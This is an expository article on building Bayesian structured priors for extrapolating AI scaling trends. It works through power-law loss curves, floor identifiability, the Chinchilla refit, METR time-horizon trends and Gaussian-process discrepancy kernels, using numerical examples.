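# Structured priors for forecasting AI capabilities from scaling trends

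## The forecasting problem and the role of a prior

Scaling trends are patterns in how the performance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems changes with training resources or release date. Developers extend these trends to judge whether a larger training run is worth its cost, and outside forecasters extend them to estimate when systems will reach some level of skill. In both cases the measurements are few and noisy, and the point being forecast lies beyond their range, so the forecast depends on an assumption about the shape of the trend.

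Forecasters usually take that shape from a *structure*, a formula or theory with a few adjustable constants. A structure may fit every available measurement and still fail at larger scale. A *flexible fit*, such as a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces), can follow almost any pattern in the data but is poorly constrained beyond the data. A *structured prior* is a compromise between the two. It is a probability distribution over possible curves, with most of the probability on curves near the structure and the rest on curves that depart from it.

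### Kinds of scaling data

The best-controlled measurements come from a single model family. Researchers train a "ladder" of models that share a design and differ in size, and they record each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. They then plot loss against compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the usual description of such plots to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who found that loss typically falls as a power law plus a constant:

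L = E + A·C^(-b)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the developer used. A is the excess over the floor, L − E, at C = 1, and b determines how fast the excess shrinks. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the formula from the assumption that the excess has a constant slope on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the excess by 10^(-b), and halving the excess always takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute. That factor is 10 for b = 0.3 and 32 for b = 0.2.

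Many studies replace the single compute term with two, one for the number of model parameters and one for the number of training tokens (word fragments). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that this version reduces to a single power law in compute if the developer divides each budget optimally between model size and data. In their experiments, no law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, and they obtained an accurate one only with 256. The formula also does not hold at every scale. Zhao and Ren describe it as the middle stretch between a plateau at small scale and the floor at large scale, and some curves have breaks where the slope changes.

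Outside the laboratory, people care less about a model's loss than about which tasks it can do. Researchers therefore also compare training compute with scores on benchmarks, fixed collections of test tasks, for models from many families. Owen and, separately, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from compute and other inputs. A percentage score cannot follow a power law throughout, since it starts near the level of guessing and cannot pass 100%. Benchmark scores are also less regular than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably; on others, performance stays flat and then jumps, gets worse with scale, or falls before it rises. Models from different families are also harder to compare, because models with equal loss tend to have equal capabilities if they were trained on the same data, and those from different families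 generally were not.

The remaining kind of data plots capability against release date instead of a resource, so forecasters can use it without knowing how developers trained the model. But the date is a proxy for compute, algorithms, data and investment together, so the trend can change whenever growth in any one of them changes.

The most widely cited measure of this kind is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. They timed professionals on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours, and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. For each system they then fitted the curve

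p(success) = σ((log h − log t)·β)

in which t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In a separate step they fitted a straight line to log h against release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and theirs gave a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

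Statisticians dispute how best to estimate h, but the exponential trend does not come from the estimation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to compute the horizons.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated doubling time was shorter for later starting dates, at 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's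 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

### Two curves that fit the same data

A small example shows why such measurements may not settle a forecast even when the formula is right. Take two power laws with a floor:

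- high-floor curve: L = 2.0 + 1.0·C^(-0.30)
- low-floor curve: L = 1.8 + 1.2·C^(-0.2124)

Let C = 1 be the smallest run on a ladder and C = 100 the largest.

| Compute C | High-floor curve | Low-floor curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.501 | 2.536 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 2.251 | 2.251 | 0.000 |
| 10^4 | 2.063 | 1.970 | 0.093 |
| 10^6 | 2.016 | 1.864 | 0.152 |

The curves coincide at both ends of the ladder and differ only slightly in the middle. Beyond C = 100 they diverge, and the gap grows towards 0.2, the difference between the floors. They differ much more in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A loss of 2.05 takes about C = 22,000 on the high-floor curve and about 1,600 on the low-floor curve. A loss of 1.95 takes about 18,000 on the low-floor curve and is unreachable on the high-floor curve with any amount of compute.

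The cause is a trade-off among the constants. Over a short range, a lower floor with a slower decline looks much like a higher floor with a faster one. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the data only weakly identify the floor, because the other coefficients shift to offset a change in it. Leaving the floor out does not avoid the problem. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refit six models from the public Pythia family without a floor, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the fit became far worse. Lourie and colleagues compared independent estimates of one law, each from 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the data, but their floors varied so much that the researchers advise against choosing between models by their extrapolated final loss.

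Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the size of the problem with an algorithm that bounds the predictions of every near-optimal fit. On a synthetic ladder, they found two power laws, both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error, whose predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ 74.6-fold at 300 times the training range. On four published ladders, fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of the spread on the published ladders reflects poor optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best fit on all four.

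### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Bayes' rule gives a way to reason about all the candidate curves at once, without picking a single winner. For a curve f it reads

p(f | data) = p(data | f) · p(f) / p(data)

The *prior* p(f) is the probability the forecaster gives a curve f before seeing these measurements. It may come from theory or from earlier model families. The *likelihood* p(data | f) is the probability of the measurements if f were the true curve, which depends on how noisy they are. The *posterior* p(f | data) is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by a constant so that the total probability over all curves is one. The *predictive distribution* for a new measurement is the average of every curve's prediction, with measurement noise included, weighted by the posterior probabilities.

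Suppose that the high-floor and low-floor curves are the only possibilities, that each has prior probability 50%, and that repeated runs scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. No number of runs at C = 1 and C = 100 can distinguish the curves, because both give the results the same likelihood. A run at C = 10 that lands exactly on the high-floor curve is 1.27 times as likely under that curve as under the other, which raises the high-floor curve's probability from 50% to 56%. The predictive distribution at C = 10^6 then has two peaks, near 2.02 and 1.86, and a mean of 1.95, which neither curve predicts.

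If the forecaster instead starts with odds of four to one on the high floor, perhaps because related model families levelled off near 2.0, the same run gives a posterior of 84% and an average forecast of 1.99. Since the data are the same, the difference between the forecasts comes entirely from the prior.

Better data would narrow the range of floors that fit but would not reduce it to a single value. If the two curves started at even odds, about thirteen runs at C = 10 with an average on the high-floor curve would raise the odds for that curve to 20 to 1. One run at C = 10^4 would be as informative as seven at C = 10, but it would use a thousand times the compute of each. If the noise were 0.01 instead of 0.05, a single run at C = 10 could favor one curve over the other by 400 to 1. But the floor can take any value, and a curve through the same end points with a floor of 1.95 passes only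 0.011 from the high-floor curve at C = 10. Even at the lower noise, one run there would favor one of those two curves over the other by less than 2 to 1.

A forecaster who reports only the best-fitting curve leaves out this range. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls such point estimates too risky for deciding whether to spend more on compute, and proposes a Bayesian method instead.

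### Noise, uncertain parameters and a wrong formula

Measurement noise is one of three reasons a forecast can miss. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few that could set an upper limit on its ability. Some of this noise is shared across models. An unusually easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it. Errors in the human task times are harder to average out, because rerunning the AI systems doesn't correct them. METR (2026) estimated in March that these errors overstate the leading models' 50% horizons by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible.

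Forecasts also miss because the parameters are uncertain even when the formula is correct, as with the two floors.

The formula itself may be wrong, meaning that no setting of its constants gives the true curve. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. The systematic difference between the true curve and the best version of the formula is the *discrepancy*, and collecting more data of the same kind does not shrink it.

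Ordinary confidence bands cover only noise and parameter uncertainty. They show how much the fitted curve would move if the measurements had come out differently, assuming the formula stays the same. Zhao and Ren plot a 90% band that widens with distance from the data, as it should, and note that it is conditional on the power law and a fixed floor. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to the date when AI systems would have a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for the limited samples of tasks, runs and models. It omits future changes in the trend and the question of whether the tasks resemble real work, which they say account for "the majority of our uncertainty". Fitting the line to the 2024–2025 models alone moved about half the probability to 2027 or late 2026, so the choice of trend shifted the forecast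 by about the interval's full width.

Bayes' rule does not remove this limitation by itself, because a curve with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability whatever the data. In the example above, all the posterior probability would go to the high-floor and low-floor curves, even if the true curve had a break at C = 1,000 and resembled neither. A structured prior therefore has to give some probability to departures from the formula, and the forecaster has to decide how much.

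That decision requires a way to compare forecasts with results. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability (for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that a forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. If the high-floor curve proves right, the forecaster who gave it 84% scores −0.18 and the one who gave it 56% scores −0.58. If the low-floor curve proves right, the same forecasters score −1.81 and −0.82, so the stronger prior loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. *Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's stated intervals, and it should be about nine in ten for 90% intervals. A method can reach that figure with intervals too wide to be useful, but the log score penalises the excess width.

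## Turning a scaling law or a theory into a prior

The most direct way to build a structured prior is to take a formula for the trend and put probability distributions on its constants. Each draw of the constants gives one curve that follows the formula, so a distribution over the constants is also a distribution over curves.

### From constants to curves

The forecaster chooses a family of curves, gives each constant a distribution, draws a few hundred sets of constants and plots the resulting curves. If many of them are absurd, the forecaster revises the distributions and draws again. Statisticians call this a *prior predictive check*. It uses general knowledge of what such curves can look like, not the measurements the forecaster will later fit.

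The check is useful because distributions that each look reasonable can together imply implausible curves. For the power law with a floor, L = E + A·C^(-b), with C = 1 at the smallest run, a forecaster who wants to stay vague might centre the floor on 1.8 and the exponent on 0.2, and let the logarithm of each vary with a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of the exponents then lie between 0.028 and 1.42. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 50 billion times as much compute at the low end of that range and 1.6 times as much at the high end. Nearly 4% of the floors exceed 10.8, the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Reducing the standard deviations to 0.35 for the exponent and 0.15 for the floor gives 95% ranges of 0.10 to 0.40 for the exponent and 1.3 to 2.4 for the floor. Halving the loss above the floor then takes between 6 and 1,000 times as much compute,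 which is still a wide range but believable.

The units of C matter too. If C counts single arithmetic operations, A is the excess loss of a model trained with one operation, which nobody can usefully estimate. For a run of 10^20 operations, A = 10,000 gives an excess loss of 1.0 when b = 0.2 and 0.01 when b = 0.3, so independent distributions on A and b produce many impossible curves. It is easier to replace A with the excess loss at the smallest measured scale and state a prior for that. Mlodozeniec and Frei make the same substitution, but they use it to bound the predictions of whole regions of constants at once.

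### The families in order of freedom

In the table, x is a single resource such as compute or data, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

| Family | Formula | Constants | Special cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A·x^(-b) | 2 | none |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·x^(-b) | 3 | pure power law if E = 0 |
| Two-variable law | L = E + A·N^(-α) + B·D^(-β) | 5 | power law with a floor if N or D is fixed |
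| Initial plateau | (L − E) / (L₀ − L)^g = A·x^(-b) | 4, or 5 if L₀ is fitted | power law with a floor if g = 0 |
| Broken law with n breaks | L = E + A·x^(-c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(-cᵢ·fᵢ) | 3 + 3n | power law with a floor if n = 0 |

The pure power law has no floor, so its loss keeps falling towards zero.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) introduced the two-variable law, often called the Chinchilla law after the model trained using it. E is the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The term in N is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model of limited size, and the term in D is the further loss from limited training. Holding D fixed gives a power law in N with a higher floor, E + B·D^(-β). Training compute is roughly 6ND, and under the law the best model size for a budget C grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). The loss above E then falls as C^(-αβ/(α+β)).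 Because the two terms add, the law implies that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount at every model size.

None of these formulas describes a model too small or too briefly trained to beat guessing. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) added an initial plateau at L₀, the loss of random guessing. As L approaches L₀, the denominator shrinks, which keeps the curve near the plateau at small x. At large x, the denominator is nearly constant, so the curve follows the power law with a floor. The constant g sets how long the plateau influences the curve. They tested the form on a simple classification problem with a known floor. The power law with a floor extrapolated accurately only when all the data lay in the power-law stretch, but the plateau form was accurate from every starting point they tried. When g is zero or more,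 the loss always falls with scale, so the form cannot represent a loss that temporarily rises.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) introduces a broken law that smoothly joins n + 1 power-law segments. The initial slope is c₀, break i occurs near x = dᵢ and adds cᵢ to the slope, and a smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper. A sufficiently negative cᵢ makes the loss rise. The plateau form with g = 1 is exactly a broken law with one break and an initial slope of zero, but for most other values of g the two families only approximate each other. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough segments the broken law can fit any smooth curve well, so the number of breaks is a strong assumption. They also report that the law extrapolates accurately, but a break beyond the largest run barely affects the data, so the prior largely determines the break's position and size in the forecast.

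Some researchers use "broken" for a sum of terms instead. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits a floor plus two power laws in compute. The steeper term matters at small scale, and the shallower one dominates at larger scale. The two-variable law has this shape when the ratio of tokens to parameters is held constant. The paper also cites theoretical support for the extra term from Paquette and colleagues, who found that even simplified models of compute-optimal training require it.

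### What a derivation constrains

Theory can also narrow the distribution of the exponent. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation for networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs, splits into separate patterns, or *modes*. Each mode has a weight λ_k, and the network needs fewer examples to learn modes with larger weights.

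1. Assume that the weights follow a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(-(1+s)) with s > 0, and that the strength of the target function in each mode falls at the same rate.
2. With P training examples and a noise level κ², the network learns mode k when λ_k is larger than about κ²/P. Setting the two equal gives the number of learned modes, k* ∝ P^(1/(1+s)).
3. The remaining error is the strength of the target in the modes not yet learned. Summing k^(-(1+s)) from k* upwards gives a total proportional to k*^(-s).
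4. Substituting for k* gives an excess loss proportional to P^(-s/(1+s)).

If the noise vanishes, the unlearned modes act as noise instead, at a level equal to the sum of their weights, about k*^(-s)/s. Step 2 now gives k* = s·P, so the number of learned modes grows in proportion to the data, and the excess falls as P^(-s).

Suppose the measured spectrum has s = 0.5. The exponent for data is then 0.33 if the noise is substantial and 0.5 if there is none, so halving the excess takes eight times as much data in the first case and four times as much in the second. A forecaster who cannot tell which case applies could centre the prior for b near 0.4 and put most of the probability between 0.33 and 0.5.

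The derivation does not fix the amplitude, the floor or the exponent for model size, and Ringel and colleagues say that the approach fails to capture the measured difference between the two exponents. The bigger limitation is that the derivation assumes infinite width, and a network in that limit does not develop new internal features as it trains. Ringel and colleagues call the limit an uncontrolled approximation for most realistic cases. Their tests use small sets of images, so a prior for language models should be wider than the gap between 0.33 and 0.5 alone suggests.

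Zhao and Ren derive a data exponent from different premises. They suppose that the r-th most common feature of the data appears with a frequency proportional to r^(-ζ), that missing it adds loss proportional to r^(-β), and that a model learns a feature the first time it appears. (This β is separate from the one in the Chinchilla law.) After D independent draws, the model has usually seen the features up to a rank of about D^(1/ζ), and the loss from the remaining features falls as D^(-(β−1)/ζ). If frequency and added loss both fall with rank as r^(-(1+s)), the exponent is s/(1+s), the same as in the noisy case above. The agreement gives some support to that value, but both derivations rely on a power law in the data to obtain one in the loss. Zhao and Ren also show that with a finite number of features, the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay.

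Alabdulmohsin and colleagues list other theoretical arguments, some of which give an exponent of 1 and some an exponent that shrinks as the dimension of the data grows. They conclude that theory alone seldom predicts the constants for modern networks.

### Derivations and past regularities

Many priors are based on exponents observed in earlier model families, not on a derivation. The forecaster expects the next family to have similar exponents. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, used a regularity of this kind to fit the two-variable law to a web-text dataset. They set α equal to β because of earlier evidence that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they obtained 0.353 for both. The constraint amounts to a prior of zero width, which fixes a at 0.5 regardless of the measurements.

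Assuming α = β implies a constant best ratio of tokens to parameters, which may be a good approximation over some ranges of compute. But Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models and found that the best ratio rises steadily with compute. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 estimate of a, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, held up worse. They put it at 0.73, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.46 to 0.50. A forecaster with a narrow prior around 0.73 would have recommended models that were much too large.

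The two kinds of prior therefore need different checks. For a derivation, the forecaster can test the premises, for example by measuring the spectrum of the new dataset, and ask whether they still hold at the target scale. A past regularity has no premises to test, so its support comes from the number of earlier cases and their similarity to the new one. The width of a prior based on it should at least match the spread among those cases. If nobody has checked a derivation's premises on the data in question, it deserves no more confidence than a regularity.

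### A Bayesian fit of the shifted power law

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, describe a full Bayesian fit for a practical problem at Meta. Engineers there want to know whether a change to a recommendation model will help at full scale when they have tested it only in small runs. For a curve with a floor, which they call a *shifted power law*, they model the loss yᵢ of a run at scale sᵢ as

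log yᵢ = log(E + A·sᵢ^(-b)) + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The unknowns E, A, b and σ are all positive, so Chen and colleagues put Gaussian priors on their logarithms, wide enough to cover plausible floors, exponents and noise levels. The floor prevents an exact solution for the posterior, so they sample from it with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which visits each region of the space of constants in proportion to its posterior probability. They run it several times and check that the runs agree.

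Each sample is a complete curve, and its height at full scale is one possible loss. Adding random noise of size σ to this loss gives a prediction for a single run. The probability that the change helps is the share of samples with a lower loss than the existing model. If only a larger gain would justify the change, the engineers can count the samples that beat the existing model by, say, 1%.

Five curves show what the samples look like. All pass through the same losses at C = 1 and C = 100, the two ends of the ladder in the earlier example.

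| Floor E | Amplitude A | Exponent b | Loss at C = 10 | Loss at C = 10^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 2.501 | 2.063 |
| 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.271 | 2.512 | 2.036 |
| 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.248 | 2.522 | 2.012 |
| 1.85 | 1.15 | 0.229 | 2.529 | 1.990 |
| 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.212 | 2.536 | 1.970 |

If these five curves were the whole sample and the existing model had a full-scale loss of 2.03, the change would have a 60% probability of helping, because three of the five end below 2.03.

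The three constants move together down the table. The loss at C = 1 is E + A, so a lower floor E needs a larger amplitude A to give the same loss there. The slope of the curve against the natural logarithm of compute is −b·(L − E). Measurements over a short range determine this slope well, and a lower floor makes L − E larger, so b has to fall to keep the product the same. At C = 10 the slopes of the five curves differ by only 4%. The curves differ clearly only in their curvature, b²·(L − E), which noise easily hides. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the near-optimal constants form a long, curved region for this reason, and Chen and colleagues chose their sampler because it handles such shapes.

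Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. They trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted five power laws with floors, using exponents from 0.24 to 0.40. The curves nearly coincided. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but the one with 0.40 best predicted runs with one to two billion examples. Halving the excess above the floor takes 18 times the data with an exponent of 0.24 and 6 times with 0.40.

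Because the constants are correlated, a prior on one also constrains the others. If a derivation put the exponent near 0.25, the curves in the table would imply a floor near 1.90, even though the derivation does not determine the floor. An error in the prior for the exponent would also shift the estimate of the floor.

### The Chinchilla replication

The best-known scaling law shows how much can go wrong when researchers publish a single set of constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how to divide compute between model size and data. Two gave values of a close to 0.50, and the third, which fitted the two-variable law, gave 0.46 with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

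In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to replicate the third method. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter and refitted the law to the remaining 240. The standard errors of their estimates are in brackets.

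| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller numbers made the optimiser stop before it reached the best fit. The same fault made the interval too narrow. The team estimated uncertainty by refitting the law to random subsets of the runs, and each refit barely moved from its starting point. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a valid interval that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably used fewer than 500. The interval Besiroglu and colleagues found for a is about 50 times as wide.

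Rounding added a separate error. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value inflates the data term by about 13%.

The original and refitted constants give similar predictions at scales where observations are plentiful, but diverge at larger scales. Both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97. With ten trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, the predictions are 1.74 and 1.84. If the developer divides compute optimally, halving the excess loss takes about 88 times the compute under the original constants and 49 times under the refitted ones. The original constants also imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's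 scale, while the refit agrees with the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train the model.

The refitted constants are also sensitive to which runs are included. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five omitted runs back, the estimate of B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.45, but the estimate of a stayed at 0.51. Above 10^26 operations, their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

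Later work supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered 115 points and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around 0.50. Starting each refit from the finished solution instead of from scratch reproduced the narrow interval. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice on dividing compute robust, because it depends on the ratio of the exponents, which the data determine fairly well. A forecast of the loss at a much larger scale depends on the floor and on each exponent separately, and those estimates changed.

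A Bayesian fit would have made the uncertainty easier to see, because it produces a range of curves. The computation could still have been faulty, which is why Chen and colleagues compare several runs of the sampler before using the result.

### When every curve in the family is wrong

Even when computed correctly, a fit can be no better than the best curves in the chosen family. Li and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law fits well near the middle of the range of model sizes but makes systematic errors towards both ends. They attribute the errors to the law's additive form, which assumes that the benefit of extra tokens doesn't depend on model size, whereas in their data it does. They fitted the Chinchilla law and a more flexible law, in which the data exponent varies with model size, to small models. They then used both to predict runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25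 billion parameters. The average error was 2.68% for the Chinchilla law and 0.50% for the more flexible one.

A scaling law can fit the available runs well and still predict larger runs poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law describes the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the researchers held back the largest runs, the law's predictions for them got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs grew.

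Chen and colleagues give examples of confident probabilities that later runs overturned. Their reported experiments use the pure power law in model size and data. Based on runs at 10% to 40% of full scale, their method gave a 92.2% probability that one change to a recommendation model called Wukong would help. Adding a run at 50% reduced the probability to 0.0%, and at full scale the change made the loss slightly worse. The power law may have been the wrong curve, but the noise estimate may also have been too small by chance, because the method fitted three constants to only four runs. The curve was clearly wrong in another case, where a small language model's losses no longer followed a power law after the researchers added film genres to its training text.

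More runs of the same kind make the problem worse. Suppose that the best curve in the family misses the true loss at the target scale by 0.05. With few runs, the posterior might have a standard deviation of 0.10 there, which would put the true loss half a standard deviation from the forecast. A hundred times as many runs at the same scales would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.01 but leave the error at 0.05, so the true loss would be five standard deviations away and its log score would fall from 1.3 to −8.8. Adding a correction term to the formula, or using a network trained on simulated curves of many shapes, can keep the forecast from becoming so narrow. Within a single family, only runs closer to the target scale would reveal the error, but the forecast was meant to avoid the expense of those runs.

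## A scaling curve with a Gaussian-process correction

A forecaster who doubts a formula can keep it and add a correction term. Each measurement is then a sum of three parts:

y(x) = m(x; θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x is a release date or the logarithm of compute, and m(x; θ) is the structure, such as a straight line or a power law with constants θ. The discrepancy δ(x) is a function of unknown shape, and ε is measurement noise with variance σ². The prior for δ is usually a Gaussian process with mean zero, so before seeing any data, the forecaster expects the curve to follow the structure and considers departures in either direction equally likely. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two reasons for using a Gaussian process: its curves are smooth if the kernel is smooth, and the calculations require fairly little computation.

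### The posterior and the kernel

A common choice for the kernel, or covariance function, is the squared-exponential:

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The amplitude s is the standard deviation of the discrepancy at any single point, so it describes how far the true curve is likely to be from the structure. The length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the discrepancy changes. Discrepancies at points one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three.

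Suppose there are n measurements. Let r be the list of residuals, y − m(x; θ), and let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between the discrepancies at the measured points. Let k* be the list of covariances between those discrepancies and the one at a new point x*. For a given θ, the discrepancy at x* has a normal distribution with

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

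where I is the identity matrix. The forecast for the curve is m(x*; θ) plus this mean, and a new measurement has an extra variance of σ². The mean is a weighted sum of the residuals. The variance depends on where the measurements lie but not on their values, so a surprising measurement moves the forecast without widening it, unless the forecaster also re-estimates s and ℓ.

Since θ is also unknown, the forecaster draws many values of θ from its posterior and repeats the calculation for each. In the likelihood for θ, the residuals are correlated, with covariance matrix K + σ²I. Ten neighbouring points above the curve are therefore much weaker evidence against a value of θ than they would be if their errors were independent.

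### One observation above the trend

The nearly straight trend in the logarithm of the time horizon makes a convenient example. Measured in doublings, a residual of 1 means a horizon twice as long as the structure predicts. Suppose that the line is known and that the last observation lies 1 doubling above it. The noise variance is 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, or about 23% of the horizon). The discrepancy variance is 0.49 (a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6), and the length-scale is one year. Based on this observation alone, the expected correction d years later is

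0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) × exp(−d²/2)

The first factor, 0.84, is the share of the residual that the model attributes to the curve rather than to noise. Nine independent observations at that date with the same average would reduce the noise variance to 0.01 and raise the share to 0.98.

The table gives the results. Its last column belongs to a different kernel, which the next part explains.

| Years after the last observation | Expected correction | Standard deviation | Standard deviation from a drifting slope |
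|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 3.23 |

After two years, the observation barely affects the forecast. The forecast horizon is only 8% longer than the structure predicts, and the standard deviation is almost back to its prior value of 0.70.

A longer length-scale delays this return but does not prevent it. With ℓ = 4 years, the correction is still 0.75 after two years, 0.51 after four and 0.11 after eight. A rising trend in the residuals does not prevent it either. If a system released a year before the last one had been exactly on the line, the residuals would have risen from 0 to 1 in a year. With the original one-year length-scale, the expected corrections would then be 0.79 at the last observation, 0.62 a year later and 0.15 after two years.

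### Choosing a kernel for extrapolation

With a squared-exponential kernel, the structure alone therefore determines the long-range central forecast. The correction improves the fit within the data and for perhaps one length-scale beyond them. After that, the central forecast returns to m(x; θ), and the correction adds the same uncertainty at five years as at fifty. The same happens with any constant-variance kernel whose correlations fade to zero with distance. For example, consider a loss curve where x counts tenfold increases in compute and the length-scale is one such increase. If the largest training run is at C = 100, a forecast at C = 10^6 would keep about 0.03% of the correction at that run.

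A constant standard deviation is hard to defend for capability trends. METR estimated doubling times of 196 days (since 2019) and 89 days (since 2024). If both trends continued from the same point, they would be 9 doublings apart after four years. A forecaster who fixed the doubling time at 196 days and used the discrepancy above would then place the faster trend 13 standard deviations from the forecast.

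An *integrated Wiener process* makes a different assumption. The slope of the discrepancy follows a random walk, and the discrepancy is the accumulated effect of that slope. If τ² is the variance that the slope gains per year, then after d years the slope has a standard deviation of τ·√d, and the discrepancy has a standard deviation of

τ·d^(3/2) / √3

if both its level and its slope started at zero. The uncertainty grows faster than in proportion to time, because an early change in the slope affects every later year. With τ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.40 doublings after one year, 1.14 after two and 3.23 after four. One standard deviation after four years is thus a factor of 9.4 in the horizon, compared with 1.6 under the squared-exponential kernel. The 89-day line would be 2.8 standard deviations from a 196-day structure, which is unlikely but no longer absurd.

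These figures cover only drift after the last observation, and uncertainty about the current level and slope adds to them. The central forecast continues in a straight line from the estimated level at the estimated slope, so a recent acceleration persists. If the forecaster has only the two observations with residuals of 0 and 1, and no other information about the trend's level or slope, the forecast is 2 doublings above the old line after one year and 3 after two. The squared-exponential kernel gave 0.62 and 0.15. The straight-line forecast's standard deviations, 0.88 and 1.77, are large because two noisy points determine a slope poorly. An informative prior on the slope would pull the forecast part of the way back toward the old line.

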